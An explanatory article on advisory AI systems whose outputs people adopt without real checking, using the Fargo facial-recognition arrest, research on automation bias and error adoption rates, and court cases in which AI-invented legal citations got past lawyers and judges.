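# When AI advice is adopted without review: advisory systems that decide in practice

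## What is advisory AI, and what is the human check supposed to do?

An advisory AI system is one whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. Hospitals, courts, police forces and insurers use such systems to suggest a diagnosis, score a risk, pick out a possible suspect or propose refusing a claim. A staff member should check the suggestion before anyone acts on it, and lawyers and engineers call this person the "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of these arrangements, reports that more than forty government policies require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them.

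Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a series of bank frauds when a facial recognition system returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential match for a person in the footage. Detectives then judged that her facial features, body type and hairstyle resembled that person's, according to court documents cited in eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months*. A warrant followed, although Lipps had no ties to North Dakota, and in July 2025 US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in custody before she appeared in a Fargo courtroom. FOX 35 Orlando's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that on December 23 the police, the state's attorney and a judge agreed to drop the charges "without prejudice", which leaves prosecutors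 free to bring them again, and that she left jail the next day. Lipps is suing the city and a detective in federal court, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). Fargo has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

The software had no power to arrest anybody. It returned a possible match, and people with the authority to stop the process took every step after that. The detectives looked at the match before acting on it, but their comparison, as the court documents describe it, repeated the software's test of whether two people look alike. A search tool built to find look-alikes will tend to return somebody who passes that test.

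### Autonomy on paper and in practice

The face search in the Fargo case had different levels of formal and de facto autonomy. Formal autonomy is how much a system may do without a person's approval, according to its design or the rules that govern its use. De facto autonomy is how far the system's output determines what happens in practice, regardless of the rules. The search had no formal autonomy, but its de facto autonomy was considerable if eSecurity Planet is right that the case relied heavily on the match.

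A reviewer can override an advisory system or rubber-stamp its output, and neither changes the system's formal autonomy. Overriding means departing from what the system proposed, as when a radiologist calls a marked spot harmless or a judge releases a defendant the system recommended detaining. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without examining whether it is right, even if it turns out to be right. A reviewer who examines each output carefully and agrees with the system a hundred times in a row is not rubber-stamping.

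Legal writers disagree about whether a person who only rubber-stamps decisions counts as a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately don't require the individual to be effective, because the laws they survey so often put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. Other scholars count only "meaningful" involvement. In earlier work on weapons, Crootof herself argued that a system with only nominal human involvement is "effectively autonomous". The disagreement is partly about terminology, because a broad definition is useful for finding all the laws that place a person beside a machine, but a narrower one is needed to identify which of those people make a real difference to decisions.

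The choice of which steps count as part of the loop also matters. In debates on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed regulating autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out systems that only recommend targets, and the people who build and use them, even though a recommendation can have lethal results.

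### From advice to action without approval

Formal autonomy is usually described as a ladder. The human factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out ten levels of automation, based on a scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. In slightly simplified wording, the levels are:

| Level | What the computer does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts alone | No automation |
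| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Action after approval |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Action without approval |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Action without approval |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Action without approval |
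| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | Action without approval |
| 10 | Acts and disregards the person | Action without approval |

Levels 2 to 5 are all advisory in the sense used above, because nothing happens at these levels until a person acts. If the reviewer does not respond, a level 5 system waits, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead with the action.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and pointed out that each can have its own level of automation. This matters for advisory systems because many of them automate almost all of the analysis but hardly any of the choice. A face search compares one image with more images than any detective could check by hand, then leaves the decision to people who saw none of the candidates it did not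 return.

The ladder records only authority, so two systems may both sit at level 5 even if reviewers reject a third of one system's suggestions and have never rejected any of the other's. The second system does the same things as a level 7 system, only with a delay. Conversely, a human may be involved even when a system could act alone. Crootof and colleagues warn against confusing what a system can do alone with whether a human is in the loop, and give the example of a car that can drive itself in all conditions but whose owner has legal reasons to take the wheel.

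### What reviewers are there for

Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role for a person working with an AI system. Only the corrective role is about catching mistakes, which include errors in the output, outputs that do not fit the situation, and bias. A person may also provide resilience, by stopping the system in an emergency, or friction, by slowing it down. For the people affected by a decision, a human can give reasons that make it legitimate, or spare them the indignity of having a machine decide their case. A person may also be there to bear liability, to keep a job (the "warm body" role), or to explain the system to its users. In the "stand-in" role, a person serves as evidence that somebody has done something about the problem.

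The list is useful because rubber-stamping undermines some of these roles more than others. An official who signs without reading can still take the blame and slow things down a little, but won't correct any errors. So an organisation may be right to say that it has a human check, even if the role it has in mind gives no protection against a wrong diagnosis or a wrong arrest. Crootof and colleagues therefore ask policymakers to specify what the human is there to do, and note that some of the roles conflict.

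### Automation bias and its two errors

Even a reviewer who takes the task of correcting a machine seriously may lean towards its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than a hundred experts helped to produce, describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. This differs from rubber-stamping, which is approving an output without examining it, and either can happen without the other. A doctor may study a scan for ten minutes and still talk herself into the software's answer, while a clerk with a quota may approve files unread despite privately thinking the software is poor.

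Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when software marks a harmless shadow on a mammogram and the radiologist orders a biopsy because of the mark. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist, seeing no marks, passes the image as clear. The Fargo arrest has the form of a commission error, though it is hard to tell from outside whether bias or simply a lack of other information led the detectives to it.

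Requiring a person to confirm every suggestion gives that person a chance to notice a bad one, but no similar chance to notice when the system has failed to make a suggestion it should have made. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to redo at least part of the original task, which is the work the system was bought to save.

Bengio and colleagues report both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation. They also find evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The largest study they describe is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The finding about attitudes is presumably a correlation, since an experimenter cannot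 easily assign people an opinion. A labelling task also carries none of the consequences of a diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues read the literature as showing that the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result, which is a good reason to look at each profession separately before generalising about advisory systems.

### The assumption in three steps

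A good deal of AI policy relies on the idea that advice is safer than action. Bengio and colleagues state one half of it when they write that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pose heightened risks "because they act autonomously, making it harder for humans to intervene". The other half, which they do not assert, is the comforting inference about systems that only advise:

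1. A person reviews the output before it takes effect.
2. The review catches serious errors.
3. Therefore an advisory system's mistakes do limited harm.

Each step can fail separately. There is no review when people approve outputs unread, and there may be none when they do not know that an AI system produced them. Before a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025, West Midlands Police in England gave a local safety group advice that cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of parliament that the error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI, but he later admitted that it came from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, as Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports. The safety group received the force's report and decided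 to ban the visiting fans, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). The group was a further human check, and the invented match got past it. That match was only one of eight inaccuracies that the police watchdog found in the advice, however, so the ban cannot be blamed on the chatbot.

The second step is false if reviewers look and still accept wrong outputs. They may lack time, skill, or any information beyond what the system gave them. Reviewers can also lose skill over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The relevant measure for this step is the error adoption rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people act on despite the check. A high overall rate of agreement does not show that the step is false,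 because reviewers should agree with a system that is usually right.

The conclusion can be false even where the check works fairly well. Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations a year, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. Of the 2,000 errors, 200 get through. The check has cut the number of harmful outcomes by 90% compared with a system that acts alone, but it hasn't made any of the remaining 200 less severe. Their severity depends on what the advice concerns and how quickly somebody can undo the result. In Fargo, Lipps first appeared in court on October 31, and the detective on her case did not learn until December 5 that she was in custody in the state, according to FOX 35 Orlando. The conclusion may also hold when both premises fail. If nobody checks a streaming service's film recommendations, the worst outcome is that someone spends an evening on a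 film they don't enjoy.

### When people ignore the advice

People sometimes reject or neglect AI advice that would have helped them. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. If a doctor overrides a correct warning, the human check makes the outcome worse than if the system had decided alone.

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are a clear case of low uptake in hospitals. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the audit logs of electronic health records, which record what staff do in the system, to study 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Changes to the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter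 drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one, which added to the amount staff had to read.

The pattern extends beyond one hospital. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. It finds that adoption was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Yet raters in these studies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages, often judged the AI's replies to be at least as good as the clinicians' own.

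Low use does not prove careful review. A clinician who never opens a draft has not reviewed it any more than one who sends it unread, and a clinician who departs from a draft may be changing its style rather than correcting an error. Still, the message drafts and the Fargo face match had very different effects on what people did, even though neither system had any formal autonomy.

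## How can a rubber stamp be told apart from justified agreement?

If a system is right 95% of the time, a conscientious reviewer will accept about 95% of its outputs. So will a reviewer who never reads the files but rejects one in twenty to look busy. Both have the same agreement rate, which is the share of all outputs a reviewer accepts. The error adoption rate separates them, because it is a share of the wrong outputs only:

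error adoption rate = P(acted on | output wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 50. Agreement is 95% whichever 50 they are.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Agreement rate | Error adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Rejects at random | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95% | 95% |
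| Rejects only right outputs | 0 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

The random reviewer rejects 5% of the cases, so on average it catches 5% of the errors and lets 47.5 through. If each case is a yes-or-no decision and a rejection reverses the answer, an average of 905 of the 1,000 decisions come out right, compared with 950 without a reviewer.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case for yes-or-no decisions. When a system is right 70% of the time and people follow it 70% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong will reach 58% on average. If *p* is the system's accuracy and *a* the agreement rate, their expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). This is never higher than *p* as long as the system beats chance, so these reviewers would be most accurate on average if they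 accepted everything. A human check can therefore be tested by comparing how often reviewers accept right and wrong outputs. If the two rates are the same, the reviewers are not detecting errors, however many outputs they reject.

Agreement is more informative once somebody has independently measured the system's error rate. If the reviewer in the example had rejected only 10 outputs, at least 40 of the 50 errors would have got through, an error adoption rate of at least 80%. In general, when the agreement rate *a* exceeds the system's accuracy *p*, the error adoption rate is at least (*a* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Without the system's error rate, even the 95% agreement between Spanish police and their risk score is compatible with good checking or none.

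Final accuracy isn't a safe substitute either. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people override the AI more often and choose their overrides well. With the second, agreement rises to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake.

### Evidence from ordinary records

Organisations and researchers have several kinds of evidence to work with, and most of it bears on the error adoption rate only indirectly.

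| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | A minimum error adoption rate, if the system's error rate is known | Whether reviewers rejected the right cases |
| Seconds per case | That nobody had time to read the file | Whether a slow reviewer thought independently |
| Logs of opened sources and edits | That the reviewer never saw the evidence or changed nothing | Whether the output needed changing |
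| Seeded errors | The error adoption rate for planted mistakes | Whether real mistakes are as easy to spot |
| Jump in decisions at a score's cut-off | That the recommendation itself moves decisions | Whether it moves them in the right direction |
| Decisions before the tool or without it | How far decisions changed | Whether reviewers examined the advice |

Timing data are better evidence that no review happened than that one did. In a dispute over an American insurer, the figure at issue was an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too little time to read a medical file. Even if the average had been ten minutes, that would not show that the doctors questioned anything.

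Averages can also hide the cases that nobody reviews. In *meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment. A hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, then reject another candidate with one click because of a low score. Review times and agreement rates for that process mean little unless somebody calculates them separately for offers and rejections.

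A log of opened sources comes closer to measuring checking, provided that it separates the underlying evidence from the AI system's explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how often participants used each. Participants who reported relying more on the system tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. The correlations were small, but they suggest that a click on "show reasoning" should not count as checking the source.

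Edits are harder to interpret, because an untouched note may simply have been correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had editing data for 960 AI-drafted notes of clinic visits. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% and family doctors 8.3%, which could mean that the specialists got worse drafts or were fussier about them.

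Rejecting the advice doesn't prove good judgement either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, finds that only 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. This is a good reason to record why people override advice, as the ICO asks organisations to do in its audit guidance, *Human review*. An auditor can check a reason such as "the address is out of date".

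### Planted errors and audits of real ones

The most direct way to measure error adoption is to plant errors and count how many go uncorrected. Biro and colleagues did this with 20 primary care physicians, who edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of them with errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, the medical reference service epocrates reports. But 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which would put the error adoption rate at 65% to 75%. A physician can improve a draft's tone without correcting its error, so researchers have to specify whether "adopted" means "sent unedited" or "sent with the error".

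Three-quarters of those physicians considered the drafts safe. Even reviewers who do have doubts may not act on them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, 21 fictional patients each, with wrong advice on 11 of them. The clinicians rated wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than right advice on a seven-point trust scale. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, an error adoption rate of 50%. (The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections; without those, the rate was 52%.) The clinicians accepted about 84% of the right recommendations, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. A survey that asks staff how much they trust a system therefore cannot replace a count of what they accept.

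Planted errors can also test human review that is already in use. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that human review is meaningful. The organisation must be able to withdraw each planted error before it reaches a patient or claimant.

Auditors can instead look for mistakes that the system made by itself. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found seven in 50 AI drafts: six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the drafts removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. One invention is far too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors. An audit also needs a comparison with unaided work. When the same physicians wrote their notes by hand, they left out the same items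 in 21 of 36 cases, so many of the omissions were probably unimportant.

Error counts before and after review can show that reviewers are catching mistakes. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find.

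### Cut-offs and comparisons with unaided decisions

Researchers often don't know which outputs were wrong, but they can still test whether the advice changed decisions. If the advice depends on a cut-off in a risk score, they can compare cases just above and below it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a tool recommends release for defendants who score up to 59 and detention from 60 upwards. Defendants at 59 and 60 are almost alike, so if judges release 80% of those at 59 and 50% of those at 60, the recommendation probably accounts for the 30-point gap.

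The gap at the cut-off measures the tool's de facto autonomy, not how often judges adopt its errors, since judges who follow good advice also produce a gap. A smooth line across the cut-off is ambiguous too, because judges might be ignoring the tool or reading the score and ignoring only the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) raises two further difficulties: machine-learning systems often divide cases by many variables at once rather than by a single score, and caseworkers act on information that administrative data do not record.

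Comparing decisions before and after a score is introduced does not require a cut-off in the score. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) makes this comparison for a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Release on non-financial bond, which requires no payment, rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. A study that stopped after six weeks would have greatly overstated the score's lasting influence.

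Measuring people's accuracy without advice also shows how many errors they would have made anyway. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 images of eardrums to 259 Swedish physicians and medical students, first alone and then with advice from an invented AI system. The advice was right for 18 images and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the advice. On the three images with wrong advice, participants were wrong 59% of the time before seeing the advice and 75% of the time afterwards.

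### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, build this baseline into their measures. Each participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The researchers set aside the cases in which the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. The remaining cases give two ratios:

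- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the system scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

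The eardrum study recorded the data needed to calculate both measures. In 1,530 cases, participants started with a wrong answer and received right advice, and they corrected themselves in 784 of these, a RAIR of 51%. In another 322 cases, they started with a right answer and received wrong advice, and they kept their answer in 148, an RSR of 46%. Some of this switching was unrelated to the advice, since participants changed to a wrong answer about 9% of the time even when their first answer and the advice were both right.

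RSR and the error adoption rate measure different things. In another 411 cases in the eardrum study, the participant was wrong at the start, received wrong advice and was wrong at the end. RSR excludes these cases because the advice did not change a right answer to a wrong one. But for a child who gets the wrong treatment, the check has failed just as it does when advice overturns a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the older method, which counts such cases as over-reliance, and ten used the method of Schemmer and colleagues.

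Reporting both ratios matters because a change to the system can improve one and worsen the other. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online workers to pick out fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR stayed at about 70%. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at accepting right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice, though the size of both effects was very uncertain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often without them (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). The overall score alone would have made the explanations look like a better safeguard against errors.

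Schoeffer and colleagues point out that the two-step procedure doesn't match many real settings, where nobody makes an independent decision before the advice arrives, and that people may cling to their first answer. An organisation can measure error adoption without changing how its staff work, but to measure RSR it has to ask them for a judgement before they see the advice.

### From the laboratory to real use

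Laboratory systems are wrong far more often than a system an organisation would normally keep in service. Schemmer and colleagues chose their hotel reviews so that the advice was right only half the time, although their model's normal accuracy was 86%, and 52% of the advice that Choudhury and colleagues gave was wrong. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, so reviewers may miss more of them when they are rare. Low stakes could have the opposite effect, making participants less careful than reviewers in practice. The hotel-review participants earned 12 cents for each right answer and the clinicians earned points, whereas a practising doctor's mistakes can harm a patient and put the doctor's licence at risk. Raees and Papangelis add that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants and seven used simulated AI. It is therefore hard to say whether a laboratory rate would be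 too high or too low for a particular hospital or court.

The mistakes that researchers choose also affect how vigilant reviewers appear. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that their three images with wrong advice were harder than the rest, which made the bad advice more difficult to detect. The same physicians would have looked more vigilant with easier images.

These problems are a reason to test each check where it operates. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight achieves its aims. Green would require agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm. But local tests need a fair number of known errors to give a precise result. If reviewers adopt 10 of 50 known errors, the true adoption rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to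 33%.

Incidents in the news cannot show how often reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. They come from real work with real consequences, but they are a selected sample, because mistakes rarely become public if a reviewer corrects them or nobody discovers them. The arrest of Angela Lipps shows that a wrong face match got past the detectives in Fargo, but not how many other wrong matches they had rejected.

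## How do invented legal citations get past lawyers and judges?

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent such decisions, with plausible names, dates and reference numbers, and lawyers call these inventions "hallucinations". They should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. The lawyer who drafts the document, any other lawyer who signs it, the lawyers on the other side and the judge all have a duty or a motive to check.

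The best-known early example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such cases, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and said their subscription gave them too little access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had not checked their work, but their opponents and the judge caught the fake cases before any ruling relied on them.

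### The lawyers who draft and sign

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, two lawyers signed for each side. On both sides, an out-of-state lawyer had prepared the documents with AI tools and verified none of the cases. A local lawyer then allowed an electronic signature to be added without reviewing the documents or knowing that the colleague had used AI. Together, the two sides cited six nonexistent cases in three filings.

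The local lawyers' signatures were rubber stamps. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp", 404 Media reports. She took all four off the case on June 8, 2026, and banned the two out-of-state drafters from the district's courts for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. The fines ranged from $1,000 for each local lawyer to $3,500 for one of the drafters, according to a news report quoted by the blogger Currier.

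Not all courts treat the second signature so strictly. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. That may be fair to the local lawyer, but a last-minute signature provides no check on the citations.

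### Reasons for not checking

Knowing that AI can invent cases is evidently not enough to make a lawyer check citations. Kathleen Wilson, who drafted Withers's filing, told the Mississippi court that she had not known about the risk. Aycock did not believe her, because courts had already dealt with so many such incidents. Two months after the hearing about her citations, Wilson filed two documents with nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, and she again admitted that she had not verified them. In Alabama, a lawyer who had cited an invented precedent promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", according to a judge quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

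Other lawyers have blamed unfamiliar software or other people. Steven Howe, the defence lawyer in *United States v. Farris* (2026), told the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that he was new to the program that had drafted his briefs. A Colorado lawyer discovered his false citations before a hearing, did not disclose them and then falsely blamed an intern, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that read the court orders in some of the best-known cases.

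Some people may not realise that they are using AI. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court. In a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper said it understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". West Midlands Police had also first attributed their invented football match to a web search.

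Lawyers usually give these explanations while facing punishment, so they are weak evidence of what happened. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases in which courts sanctioned lawyers. Many of the judges noted that admitting AI use was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. Lawyers therefore have a reason to admit using AI, and also to present a habit of not checking as a single mistake.

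Inexperience does not explain the failures either. Wilson runs a one-person firm with no policy on AI, but Howe had practised for 40 years without disciplinary action. In a $21 million High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

### Opposing counsel

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to look up a citation, since exposing a fake discredits their opponent. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which the lender's lawyer noticed that the borrower's lawyer had cited six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The borrower's side blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases. It then admitted "a serious error" in its reply brief, which contained still more fakes, bringing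 the total to 23. The court upheld every order under appeal.

In the Withers case, all four lawyers first learned from the judge that their own filings contained false citations. So neither side had pointed out the other's, even though each was arguing against cases it could not have read.

### Judges and arbitrators

Aycock's court noticed the problem before ruling on the motions, when it could not find some of the cases cited in the supporting briefs. Other courts have included false citations in their own decisions.

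In many American courts, a judge may ask one side's lawyer to draft the order and then edit or sign it. The Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* shows how an invented case can pass from a party's argument into a court's ruling by this route:

1. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. An assistant district attorney, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write the state's briefs against the request and did not verify the citations.
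2. Leslie also used AI for a proposed order denying the request. The trial judge adopted much of it, as Scarcella (2026) reports, and issued the order in September 2025.
3. Payne appealed. Leslie filed a further brief in December, from which she later withdrew nine authorities.
4. After oral argument in March 2026, the Supreme Court asked the state to explain nine citations in the trial court's order that were invented or did not support the point made. Leslie then identified 12 more bad citations in her earlier briefs.

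The opinion does not mention the defence objecting to the citations in the trial court. When a justice asked Leslie at the argument whether her version of the order had contained the false citations, she said she did not believe so. A week after the court demanded an explanation, she acknowledged how she had prepared her version.

On May 5, 2026, the Supreme Court vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. The justices did not decide whether Payne should have a new trial, so nobody can say whether the false citations changed the result. Leslie had argued that the ruling was correct even without the citations, according to Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case*. Payne's lawyer complained that the misconduct was delaying her appeal.

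The trial judge was reviewing a prosecutor's draft and may not have known that AI had been used to write it. The Supreme Court urged trial judges to review proposed orders with the possibility of AI use in mind. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that in October, judges in Cherokee County, near Atlanta, began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in their filings. Disclosure can help a judge decide which filings to be suspicious of, but someone still has to look up the cases.

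A Georgia court had issued such an order before Payne's. In June 2025, a state appeals court vacated that earlier order, which appeared to be the first known ruling in favour of a party relying on fake AI-generated cases, according to Belanger (2025, *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*).

In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker in place of a court, and no judge reads the decision unless somebody challenges it. An association of Quebec care providers and one of its members brought a claim against a Montreal health authority. The arbitrator dismissed it in August 2025 because the agreed deadlines had passed, according to the Quebec Superior Court's *Jugement sur demande en annulation d’une sentence arbitrale*. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, reproduces the main passages of the judgment in translation. The losing side asked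 the court to annul the award. The court looked up the reference numbers in the arbitrator's citations and found that they led to other decisions. None of the authorities he had used to support his own reasoning existed.

The court had no direct evidence of how the arbitrator had written the award, but it inferred from the citations that he had probably delegated his authority to an AI system and given up reviewing the result. It annulled the award on April 22, 2026, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court said that the result might be different if AI had played a minimal part or affected only a less important issue. Here, the false authorities were the whole legal basis for the award, and a party could reasonably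 think that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider.

### Chatbots and tools made for lawyers

Invented citations have been linked to products sold to lawyers as well as to general-purpose chatbots, so switching to professional research tools may not prevent errors like those in Mata. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people caught with hallucinations in their documents were most often using chatbots. Vaquill examined 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and found a named tool in 117. ChatGPT or another GPT model was named in about 57 of these, and a product sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. These figures do not show which type of tool is riskier, since nobody knows how many lawyers use each one without incident.

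Legal research tools have also made errors in direct tests. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The tools tested search a collection of legal documents and give the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong or if its source does not support it, so these are not rates of invented cases. The tests are also old by AI standards.

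Newer models seem to invent far fewer sources. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian press article from November 2026, that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works. That study was not specific to law, so it doesn't replace the error rates for legal products.

A brief drafted with AI can misstate the law even when every case it cites is real, as happened in *United States v. Farris*. John Farris was appealing an increase in his sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the brief. Howe then spent six hours working on the draft. The brief contained three false quotations and misdescribed two of the decisions it cited. It cited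 one as having reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld the increase.

Howe spent six hours editing the brief, so this failure differs from signing a document unread. Checking only that the cited cases existed, whether by hand or with software, would not have caught any of these errors. Someone had to read the decisions and compare them with the brief, which the judges did after noticing that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed Howe, denied him payment for the appeal and ordered new briefs, which delayed Farris's case.

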